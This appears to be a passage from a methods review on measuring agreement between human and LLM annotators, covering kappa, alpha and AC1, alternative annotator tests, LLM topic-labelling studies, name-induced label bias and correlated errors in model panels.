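Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary. They also proposed them for kappa, whereas *AnyGroundBench* applies them to AC1, which is much higher than kappa when ratings are lopsided. In the 100-label example, the raters' agreement is "poor" by Fleiss' kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Krippendorff recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. This rule is stricter, but it doesn't account for the difficulty of the task either.

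A better yardstick is how well people agree with one another on the same items. The experts in the synchrotron study had an alpha of 0.57 among themselves, so an LLM that had an alpha of 0.55 with them would agree with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The same 0.55 would be a bad result if the experts had reached 0.85. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) applies this idea by adding the LLM to the pool of annotators and comparing the mixed group's alpha with that of the people alone.

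### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two alphas by eye does not show how large a gap is acceptable or whether the gap could be due to chance. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It requires at least three people and 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled.

The tester leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the LLM's label or that person's is closer to the remaining people's labels. For labels from a fixed list, the closer label is the one that matches more of the remaining people's labels. For free text, it is the one with the higher average similarity to them. Suppose that over 100 items the LLM is closer on 12, the person is closer on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the LLM is at least as close on 82 percent of items and the person on 88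 percent.

Because the LLM is much cheaper than the person, the test allows it to fall short by a margin, ε, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The LLM passes if a paired t-test shows that its 82 percent is significantly above the person's 88 percent minus ε. The p-value is about 0.006 with a margin of 0.2 and about 0.23 with a margin of 0.1, so the same labels can justify replacing an expert but not a crowdworker.

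The tester repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the people. A second figure, the average advantage probability, is the mean of percentages like the 82 above. It is the chance that the LLM does at least as well as a randomly chosen person. This figure is better for comparing models because it does not depend on the margin.

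Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. Whether a model passed had little to do with how often it matched the majority label.

| Dataset | People's agreement with each other | GPT-4o's match with the majority | Share of people GPT-4o beat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between pairs of words, 16 categories | 33% | 38% | 50% | Pass |
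| Which of two chatbot conversations is better, 3 categories | 66% | 68% | 0% | Fail |

In the one free-text task, people described abstract shapes, and the test scored the descriptions by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash passed. Of the ten tasks, this is the closest to free naming, though a topic label has to summarise many documents rather than describe one picture.

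#### When different people rate different items

The test assumes that the same people label all the items, so it can't be used for designs like that of the synchrotron study. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one of the three labels with the LLM's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this several hundred times. The LLM passes if, in at least 95 percent of the samples, the second alpha is no more than a small margin below the first.

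The margin is a tenth of the disagreement among the human raters, measured as 1 − alpha. If three experts have an alpha of 0.57, the margin is 0.1 × 0.43, or 0.043, so the panel that includes the LLM must have an alpha above about 0.53. If the experts' alpha is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. Results depended mostly on the dataset. Every model passed when judging opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set of texts about loneliness, where human raters reached an alpha of 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached only 0.61. A model that would pass with 300 items usually needed only about 100.

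One dataset, a set of photographs, also had trusted correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human rater passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test detects weak labellers when the human raters are mostly right, as they were here (94 percent accuracy).

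A pass means that the LLM can replace one of the human raters, which means little if the raters do not agree with one another. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, because the margin grows with human disagreement. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. The 100 labels in the example have an alpha of −0.03, so the tester would first have to collect ratings of labels that vary more in quality.

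### Choosing and reporting

The tester should choose the statistic before seeing any ratings, because someone who chooses afterwards tends to pick the one that gives the highest agreement. The choice depends mainly on the type of rating and the likely distribution of the ratings.

| Ratings | Statistic | Report alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories, none of them dominant | Fleiss' kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha if ratings are missing | Observed agreement |
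| One category takes most of the ratings | Fleiss' kappa and Randolph's kappa together | Agreement on the rare category, results on control items |
| A scale, such as 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha for ordered categories | Share of identical ratings |
| Labels in free text | Krippendorff's alpha with a semantic distance | The encoder, examples of close and distant pairs |
| Labels from an LLM and several people | Krippendorff's alpha with and without the LLM | Result of an alternative annotator test |

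AC1 can replace Randolph's kappa in the second row. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language data, notes that recent studies of very uneven categories report AC1 beside kappa. Reporting both AC1 and Randolph's kappa is unnecessary because they usually give similar values when one category dominates, but neither should be reported alone.

Readers also need the number of items, raters and categories, the share of ratings in each category, the treatment of missing and invalid answers, and an interval. With these they can calculate most of the other statistics themselves. For the 100 labels with 25 controls that every rater rejected, a full report fits in a few sentences:

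Three raters judged 100 LLM labels as acceptable or not. They accepted 97 percent of the labels, and no two raters rejected the same one. On average, two raters agreed on 93 percent of the labels. Randolph's kappa for two categories was 0.87 (95 percent interval 0.79 to 0.95), but Fleiss' kappa was −0.03. The raters also judged 25 labels that we had swapped in from other topics, and all three rejected every one.

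## How closely LLM labels match human judgement

Most studies that compare LLM labels with human judgements report favourable results, but they use very different tests. In some, readers choose which label they prefer. In others, researchers check whether a person and an LLM give a cluster the same name, or put a document in the same category. Much of the evidence on naming clusters comes from models released before 2025. The newest models in these comparisons, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were tested in a study of yes-or-no labelling.

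### Preferring one label to another

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Narrative Topic Labeling* (Piper and Wu, 2025) compared human and LLM labels for 50 news articles and 50 passages from nineteenth-century novels. Four LLMs each listed three topics for every text, from the most general to the most specific, and two humanities undergraduates did the same. The researchers picked one level for each text and showed the five labels from that level, in random order, to two crowdworkers. Each of the 200 crowdworkers ranked the labels for one text from best (1) to worst (5).

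| Source of the label | Average rank, news | Average rank, fiction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.40 | 2.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.81 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.84 | 2.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.84 | 2.83 |
| Students | 2.79 | 3.23 |

For news, the differences between label sources were not statistically significant. For fiction, the students' labels ranked last, significantly below those from Gemma 2 and GPT-4o.

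Only two people judged each text, and they often disagreed. Piper and Wu report that the two ranks for a label typically differed by one place and were within two places more than 80 percent of the time, which they describe as a high degree of alignment. But two people ranking five labels at random would also typically differ by one place, and would be within two places 76 percent of the time. Averaging 100 such rankings can still show a general preference, but two rankings are little help in deciding which label suits a particular text.

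The scoring rule also affected the ranks. When several sources produced the same label, each received the best rank given to any copy. If people ranked at random but kept copies together, a label from two sources would average 2.5 and a label from one source 3. At least two models gave identical labels for 98 percent of the news articles and 94 percent of the novel passages, so the models often benefited. The students' labels benefited whenever they matched a model's, which happened for 50 percent of the articles and 72 percent of the passages, so the rule probably does not explain their poor result on fiction. A better explanation may be that two undergraduates set a low standard for labelling Victorian novels.

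An older study, *Evaluation of text cluster naming with generative large language models* (Preiss, Arbeit and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. It compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's names with human names for clusters of research abstracts and clinical notes, using four ways of describing a cluster in the prompt. Names from the best prompt beat the human names on every aspect of quality in both collections, although quality varied with the prompt and the collection. Comparing the best of four prompts with the human names favours the LLM, because the top result is usually a little inflated by chance. A fairer test would choose the prompt on some clusters and compare its names with human names on others.

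### Naming the same clusters separately

Human labels provide more independent evidence when the person writes them without seeing the LLM's labels. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with an LLM's for 15 clusters of sentences that a model had written while working through problems. OpenAI's o4-mini gave each cluster a title and description, and one person wrote their own from the example sentences. Eight pairs matched exactly, six matched partly and one did not match.

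The paper counts exact and partial matches together and treats the result, 14 out of 15 (93 percent), as strong validation. Exact matches alone make up 53 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 30 to 75 percent because there are so few clusters. Only one person named the clusters, so we can't tell whether two people would have matched more often than that person and o4-mini did.

In *Large Language Models for Thematic Summarization in Qualitative Health Care Research*, Castellanos, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used LDA to find 310 topics in posts from an online nurses' forum during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Two people read the ten leading posts for each topic and named it, and GPT-3.5 wrote a theme and several subthemes for it. Two of the researchers then compared the human and LLM themes on a seven-point scale of their own.

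| Result of the comparison | Topics |
|---|---|
| The themes match | 95 |
| An LLM subtheme matches the human theme | 101 |
| The LLM's theme differs, and people had found the topic incoherent | 51 |
| Some subthemes differ significantly | 15 |
| The LLM's theme is too broad | 30 |
| The LLM's theme is specific but different | 4 |
| The LLM's theme is specific, but people had found the topic incoherent | 14 |

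The paper reports 80 percent agreement (247 of 310), which is the sum of the first three rows. The third row is an odd thing to count as agreement, because people had read the posts and found no common subject, while the LLM had named one. Counting these topics as disagreements lowers the figure to 63 percent, and counting only matching main themes lowers it to 31 percent. One could also argue that an incoherent topic has no right name and leave out all 65. Matches at either level then make up 196 of the remaining 245 topics, which is again 80 percent.

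Castellanos and colleagues do report how well people agreed with each other. The two human coders chose matching themes for 68 percent of topics in the first round and 94 percent after a second. The 68 percent is the better comparison for the LLM, which had no second round. It is well above the LLM's 31 percent for matching main themes and close to its 63 percent when subthemes are included, but the LLM had several chances to match because it gave each topic several subthemes. The paper also calls its 80 percent "substantial agreement", a term from the scale for kappa, although the figure is raw agreement.

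### Recognising or accepting a label

Murray and colleagues tested whether people could match a cluster to its label. An annotator saw the titles of three prominent papers from a cluster and its main journals, then chose from four labels. The three wrong labels belonged to other clusters in the same field. The annotators, who were among the paper's authors, did this for 50 clusters in each of four fields, once with GPT-4's labels and once with labels that listed twelve characteristic terms.

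| Field | Right with GPT-4's labels | Right with lists of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 78% | 70% |
| Cancer research | 82% | 90% |
| Artificial intelligence | 90% | 92% |
| Psychology | 82% | 94% |

Overall, annotators were right 83 percent of the time with GPT-4's labels and 86.5 percent with the lists, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The largest gap was six clusters, in psychology. Annotators said they looked for words that the list and the paper titles had in common, which gave the lists an advantage that has little to do with describing a topic well. For example, they could match a plant biology cluster to its list through the unusual word "abscisic" without knowing that abscisic acid is a plant hormone. With GPT-4's labels, they relied more on understanding the topic.

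Two annotators took the plant biology test with GPT-4's labels and chose the same label for 38 of the 50 clusters (76 percent). If each was right 78 percent of the time and they made mistakes independently, they would have agreed on only about 62 percent. They probably made mistakes on the same clusters, which suggests that the mistakes came from problems with some labels or clusters rather than from inattention. The test shows that people can usually recognise GPT-4's labels, but it included no human-written labels, so it doesn't show that GPT-4's are as good as a person's. The researchers also picked the wrong answer options at random, and using labels from neighbouring clusters would have made the test harder.

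An easier test is to ask people whether they accept a label. In *Enhancing Topic Interpretability with ChatGPT*, Alsulami and Thafar (2025) had ChatGPT label five LDA topics from 44,000 posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Most of the 39 graduate students with programming skills they surveyed accepted all five labels.

The paper's list of topics makes this result hard to trust. The keywords for "Programming Errors and File Operations" include "lt", "gt", "div" and "amp", which are fragments of HTML code, while those for "HTML/XML Encoding and Syntax" include "error", "file" and "run". These two labels appear to be swapped. Two other topics have identical keywords but different labels, "UI/UX Design and Functionality" and "Database Operations and Queries". If participants saw the topics in this form, most of them approved labels that belonged to other topics.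 Even if the errors are only misprints in the paper, the study included no deliberately wrong labels to test whether participants would reject them.

Participants also rated how well ten sample posts fitted their labels. Alsulami and Thafar report Kendall's *W* of 0.99 for these ratings, a statistic that is 1 when all raters put the items in the same order. They also report an average rank correlation of 0.23 between pairs of raters. For *m* raters with an average correlation of *r*, the two are linked by

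$$W = \frac{1 + (m-1)r}{m}$$

With 39 raters and a correlation of 0.23, *W* should be about 0.25, so the two figures can't both be right. The lower figure fits much better with how hard it usually is to rate labels.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Fixed lists of topics allow a cleaner comparison than free naming. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, 2026), an LLM sorted people's requests for advice from chatbots into seven broad topics. One of the researchers and a paid annotator labelled 100 of the requests without seeing the LLM's choices.

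| Comparison | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 76% | 0.72 |
| LLM and first person | 67% | 0.61 |
| LLM and second person | 67% | 0.61 |

With a finer list of 25 topics, the two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70, and the LLM agreed with them at kappas of 0.55 and 0.57.

Baek and colleagues describe the LLM as within the range of human disagreement, but its kappas with the two people are about 0.1 to 0.15 below the kappa between them. All three labels matched on 57 of the 100 requests, and all three were different on four. The LLM was the only one to differ on 19 requests, while each person was the only one to differ on 10. A sample of 100 requests is too small to rule out chance as part of the reason for this gap.

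Newer models did better in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The three researchers took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each task. Thirteen LLMs, from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the texts with the same written instructions as the researchers, who worked separately and did not discuss difficult cases. The researchers also recruited 165 crowdworkers.

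Apart from one older, weaker model, the LLMs agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. On tasks where the researchers agreed less among themselves, the LLMs also agreed with them less. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than the LLMs did.

An LLM can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it makes fewer errors than they do. Suppose two people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time and err independently. They will agree on 68 percent of texts. An LLM that is right 95 percent of the time, and also errs independently, will agree with each of them on 77 percent. Agreement with people is therefore a poor measure of an LLM's accuracy when the people are unreliable. Nakamura and colleagues similarly note that when a person and an LLM disagree, the person is not automatically right.

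Two features of the design may have helped the LLMs. The researchers drafted the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, which may have produced wording that is easy for LLMs to follow. They also had to reconstruct the instructions from published articles and were not experts in every subject, which may have lowered agreement among people. The main findings held when they repeated the analysis with the original, more detailed instructions from three studies. The tasks were to judge whether a text fits a concept, such as presenting climate change as a security threat, which is different from choosing among twenty topics. The study did not test free naming of topics.

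### Judging whether a theme fits

Some studies compare LLMs' ratings of labels with people's. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) used 70 summaries that a Claude model had written from more than 13,000 employee survey comments. Each summary had three themes, and each theme had a name, a description and a quotation. People and five LLMs rated how well the three parts of each theme fitted together, from 1 (not aligned) to 3 (completely aligned).

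| LLM judge | Raw agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Alpha, ignoring order | Alpha, ordered scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 79% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Titan Express | 78% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Nova Pro | 76% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

A raw agreement of 79 percent and a kappa of 0.41 imply a chance agreement of about 64 percent. This would happen if the people and the LLM each gave the top score to about four themes in five. Frequent use of the top score could therefore explain most of the 79 percent agreement.

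Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears to be the best judge by kappa (0.44), although its raw agreement is among the lowest. This is probably a mistake in the paper. When alpha ignores the order of the scores, it should almost equal Scott's pi, which is never higher than Cohen's kappa, yet Titan Express has an alpha of 0.41 and a kappa of only 0.35. Swapping the kappas for Titan Express and Sonnet would make every row consistent and give Titan Express the highest kappa. The paper doesn't report agreement between people, so it is unclear whether 0.44 is good for this task.

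In *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), GPT-4o and two people judged whether the categories in a taxonomy had the right level of detail relative to the categories above them. GPT-4o's kappas with the two people were 0.46, higher than the 0.35 between the two people. On the 66 items where they agreed, GPT-4o gave the same answer 85 percent of the time.

They also judged whether each category was new. The two people agreed on 74 percent of these items, but their kappa was only 0.19. One had called 27 percent of the categories new and the other 11 percent, so they would have agreed on 68 percent by chance. GPT-4o's kappas with them were 0.17 and 0.23, so it matched the people about as well as they matched each other, but only because the two people agreed little more than chance would predict.

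### How the design changes the verdict

| Study | What raters or models did | Agreement between people | LLM result | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper and Wu | Ranked five labels | Ranks typically one place apart | Level with students on news, two models ahead on fiction | No |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Named clusters | None reported | 53% exact, 93% with partial matches | No |
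| Castellanos and colleagues | Named topics | 68% at first | 31%, 63% or 80% | No |
| Murray and colleagues | Picked one label of four | 76% in one field | 83% right | No |
| Alsulami and Thafar | Accepted or rejected labels | Two conflicting figures | All five labels accepted | No |
| Baek and colleagues | Chose one of seven topics | Kappa 0.72 | Kappa 0.61 | Yes |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Answered yes or no | Varied between tasks | About as high as between people, except for one older model | Yes |
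| Bedemariam and colleagues | Rated fit from 1 to 3 | None reported | Kappa 0.34–0.44 | Yes |
| *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* | Judged level of detail | Kappa 0.35 | Kappa 0.46 | Yes |

None of the studies that tested free-text labels corrected for chance agreement. This matters most when people accept or reject labels or rate them on a short scale. It matters less when people name clusters themselves, because two people will rarely invent the same name by luck. In the naming studies, the decision about what counts as a match matters far more, since it moved one result from 31 to 80 percent and another from 53 to 93 percent.

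The LLMs' kappas are also misleading unless compared with the human figures. The LLM's kappa of 0.61 in the advice study was below that study's human standard, while GPT-4o's kappa of 0.46 in the taxonomy study was above the human standard there.

Preference studies are the least suited to measuring agreement because they show which label readers like, but not whether people would sort articles in the same way. A reader who ranks five labels compares them with each other, so an LLM's label can rank first even if nobody would have written it. In one pair from Piper and Wu, readers preferred an LLM's "memorial" to a student's "family" for the same news article. The two labels would put the article in different parts of an archive.

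### Where people and LLMs disagree

Many disagreements are about how specific a label should be. News readers in Piper and Wu's study generally preferred the narrower label, such as "prostate cancer" over "health awareness" for an article about a sports presenter's diagnosis. For fiction, they sometimes preferred the broader one, such as "urban life" over "London". The students' news labels were usually more general than the models'. In the nurse-forum study, the LLM's labels were often more general than the human ones. For example, people named one topic "Knowledge about virus", and GPT-3.5 called it "COVID-19 and its implications for healthcare workers". Even two people had a kappa of only 0.35 on level of detail, so the right level may depend on what the labels are for. A prompt that states their purpose and gives examples of the right breadth should remove some of these differences.

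Venhoff and colleagues found that the human labeller tended to name what sentences were about, while o4-mini named what they did in the reasoning. For example, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" where o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Both labels are accurate, but they would group new sentences differently, since a sentence that applies an economics formula fits only o4-mini's label. The prompt told o4-mini to look for the function of the sentences, which probably caused part of the difference. The same can happen with customer messages, where "refunds" names a subject and "complaints" names what the customer is doing.

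When labellers choose from a fixed list, they disagree most about categories with vague boundaries. Baek and colleagues used F1 to compare the LLM's labels with those of each of two people. The two scores were 0.96 and 1.00 for relationships and emotions, 0.86 and 0.90 for technology and science, and 0.41 and 0.35 for "other". The two people also applied overlapping categories inconsistently. One put 12 requests under personal decisions and recommendations, and the other put 23 there. The paper's example of a request for films like *Star Wars* could go in that category or under creative work and media.

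People can often tell when a text is ambiguous. One annotator recorded their confidence in each label, and the LLM agreed with them on 89 percent of the requests they felt sure about and 41 percent of those they felt unsure about. Across 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues similarly found that LLMs disagreed with people, and with other LLMs, mostly on texts that also divided people. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among people and between people and capable LLMs.

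High agreement on a category does not always mean its boundary is clear. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings*, GPT-4.1's labels had an F1 of 0.93 for religion and 0.46 for lifestyle, advice and personal development. Religion is the more concrete topic, but it is also the most common, and F1 rises with a topic's frequency. If 87 percent of segments were about religion, a program that labelled every segment as religion would also have an F1 of 0.93 for that topic.

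LLMs also tend to identify themes where people find none. Castellanos and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the coherence of 51 nurse-forum topics that people had found incoherent but GPT-3.5 had named anyway. GPT-4 judged 49 of them coherent. In one of these topics, GPT-3.5 had produced the subtheme "Need for better protection and compensation" from a single post that mentioned hazard pay. The LLM judges in the employee survey made a similar error, sometimes rating a theme "completely aligned" when people had noticed that the quotation did not match or that the description left something out.

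Clearer category definitions would not stop an LLM from naming a cluster that has no clear subject, because asking for a name implies that the cluster has a subject. The prompt can offer "no clear topic" as an answer, and the tester can include some groups of randomly chosen documents to see whether the LLM ever gives that answer.

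## When high scores mislead, and how to check

### Repeatable but wrong

A labeller that repeats the same mistake in every run gets a perfect consistency score, like Labeller A in the phone-shop example. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found much the same in two small open models from 2024. Each model scored 300 answers to questions on facts, reasoning, writing and other subjects three times, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers.

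| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount by which the model scored too high | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable model was further from the human scores. Noise in the human scores does not explain the gap, because the correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.97. Human ratings rarely agree that closely. GPT-2, a tiny model, wrote the answers, so perhaps many were obviously bad to everyone.

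Scoring answers differs from labelling topics, but *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) found a similar gap on a labelling task. When GPT-4o mini looked for products listed under the wrong brand, it gave the same answer in all five runs on 99 percent of cases, yet its F1 was only 0.83. On a second task, matching records of the same product, it scored 0.948, while a simple program that counted shared words scored 0.950. It is worth comparing a high score with that of a simple program like this before trusting it.

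To find repeated mistakes, people have to label a random sample without seeing the LLM's labels. The tester then needs to check the direction of the errors as well as their number. A correlation would be the same if Llama had scored every answer another 23 points higher. For topic labels, the tester can compare how many documents the LLM and the people put in each topic. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of LLM labelling for social science, recommends measuring errors separately for each category. If 5 percent of messages are about delivery and the LLM misses all of them, its accuracy can still be 95 percent.

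### What stable labels are good for

Run-to-run consistency is still useful evidence about individual texts. In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) had GPT-4 redo 27 labelling tasks from published social science, labelling every text at least seven times at a temperature of 0.6. GPT-4 gave the same label every time for 85.1 percent of texts, and on these it agreed with the original human labels 19.4 percentage points more often than on the rest.

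The average accuracy over the 27 tasks was 85.5 percent. If that also holds for all the texts pooled, GPT-4 was right on about 88 percent of the stable texts and 69 percent of the unstable ones. But there were so many stable texts that they would contain about two thirds of all the errors, which someone who reviewed only the unstable texts would miss.

GPT-4 is an old model, and recent results are more mixed. Nakamura and colleagues report that repeated runs of one model can identify ambiguous texts, with varying success. They rely more on disagreement between different models. If a share *p* of their 13 models answers "yes" for a text, they measure disagreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), the chance that two labels drawn at random differ. In the tasks where people agreed best, this averaged 0.075 for texts on which all three people agreed and 0.250 for texts that divided them. Unstable labels are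 therefore a good way to find hard texts, but stable labels still need checking.

### Names that change the label

Irrelevant details in a text can push a model's labels the same way in every run. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, tested this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." They made four more versions of each statement by adding a party's name after "We". Two OpenAI models and two Llama models from 2024 or earlier labelled all 1,000 versions as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration, ten times each at temperature 0.

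The models were fairly consistent across the ten runs, with most alphas around 0.8 or higher and those of the Llama models close to 1. No party's name made a model significantly less consistent, but the names did change the labels.

| Party named | Change in "positive" labels | Change in "negative" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
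| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

The same statements were about 30 points more likely to be labelled positive when attributed to the Greens than when attributed to the Freedom Party. A study that used these labels to compare the two parties would find a large difference even if their manifestos were identical.

People showed a similar bias in the original experiment, but only for the Greens and the Freedom Party. According to an earlier version of the study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 22 points for people and 46 for the language models. These figures come from a statistical model that accounts for differences between statements, while the 13.9 in the table comes from one that does not, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

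The effect remained when the researchers told the models to ignore the party. Whether the effect is an error depends on the task. A party's name helps in working out what the party meant, but not in judging the wording alone.

Other names have similar effects. Camuffo and colleagues added a sentence naming a backer to a prompt about a company's business model. Ratings were about 13 points higher when the backer was Peter Thiel or Elon Musk than when it was someone unknown. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b judged 1,075 posts by Spanish politicians while playing various readers. On a scale from −1 to 1, support for the same post fell by 0.10 when it was attributed to Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo and by 0.19 when it was attributed to Santiago Abascal. This second study is weaker evidence about labelling because the prompt asked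 the model for a reader's reaction.

A tester can check whether names affect the labels by changing the names and labelling the texts again. They could swap the newspapers' names in 200 news articles and count how many topic labels change. If more labels change than between two identical runs, the names are having an effect. Removing names before labelling helps, but the rest of the text may still reveal the source. Yeste and colleagues removed all mentions of the three leaders and their parties, and a simple keyword search still flagged 46 percent of the posts as implausible under at least one of the three names. A post that speaks for the government, for example, could only be by Sánchez, the prime minister.

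### Models that agree with each other

Testers often compare several models with each other because it is cheaper than asking people to label the data. de Melo (2026), in *Cross-Provider Consistency of LLM-Based Semantic Enrichment for e-Science Workflows*, had models from five companies sort 2,387 hit songs into ten themes. The kappas between models ranged from 0.70 to 0.81. Love and relationships was the most common theme for all five, with 27 to 33 percent of songs, but the second most common was sex for some models and heartbreak for others. de Melo concludes that the choice of company hardly affects the overall results, but acknowledges that without human labels, there is no way to tell whether the themes are right. The kappas would be just as high if all five models wrongly put songs about breakups under "love".

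*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) compared models with a non-expert and a professional annotation team. The raters read 90 astronomy research questions with summaries of later papers, and decided whether the later work had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it.

| Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Non-expert and professional team | 0.17 |
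| Non-expert and each of five models | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Professional team and each of five models | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Each pair of models | 0.20 to 0.71 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had the highest kappa, 0.71, but both used little more than two of the four labels. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used all four and still had a kappa of 0.60. A tester who compared only these two newer models would have thought the labels fairly reliable, although neither model had a kappa above 0.21 with a human rater. With 90 questions, the 95 percent interval for kappa is roughly 0.02 to 0.32 between the two human raters and 0.46 to 0.74 between the two newer models, so chance does not explain the difference.

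#### Why a panel repeats the same mistakes

Voting among several models works well if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the most common one among 100 people.

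Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, this is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Nine models count as nine independent votes if their errors are unrelated, but as one vote if they always err together. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

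The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0 percent of pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. Giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly helped. If the models had the same error rates but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right on about 94 percent of pairs. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels (9.1 percent) were wrong.

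Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since the 100 people often disagreed. But on the pairs where at least 80 percent of people gave the same answer, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Models are trained on much of the same text, and every model on a panel gets the same vaguely worded prompt. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, as each of the three most similar pairs of models came from two different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

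A panel can still be better than one model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested labels for online products, a panel of 21 model-prompt combinations beat every member, although it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new model helped more than adding a new prompt.

Testers can calculate the same figure for their own panel if people have labelled a random sample. They should also have people check some of the unanimous labels, which reviewers usually skip.

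#### When the categories are the problem

Low agreement between people can mean that one of them was careless or that the instructions allow several answers. In Mao's study, the non-expert labelled 9 of the 90 questions as ignored by later research, while the professional team labelled 24 that way. They seem to have used different thresholds for "partly addressed". Even on the 31 questions where the team was most confident, its kappa with the study's main model was only 0.11.

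Mao also replaced the label names with codes such as "L1" and kept the definitions. Two runs of the main model with the same prompt had kappas above 0.9, but the kappa between the original and coded versions was 0.57, so the model was evidently relying partly on the label names. This test is easy to repeat with a list of topics, and a large change suggests that the definitions are not detailed enough.

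A second test paired each question with the papers for a different question. The model still labelled 20 percent of the questions as addressed by research, compared with 74 percent when it had the right papers. Mismatched pairs check a model in the same way that control items check human raters.

Mao concludes that the problem lay in the categories rather than the model, and recommends measuring agreement between people before comparing any model with them. This is good advice, but the study used only two human raters, one of them a non-expert who wrote the paper, so it provides limited evidence about how clear the categories were.

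### How label errors change conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often LLM labels lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on the economy than another's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the effect was statistically significant with the LLM labels but not with the human labels, or the reverse.

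Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 percent of hypotheses, and those from the smallest models for about half. The most common error was missing a real effect. The rate of wrong conclusions varied from 5 percent for detecting humour to more than 65 percent for some classifications of ideology. It was close to 70 percent for results near the usual threshold for statistical significance, where a few changed labels can change the conclusion. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where people agreed closely.

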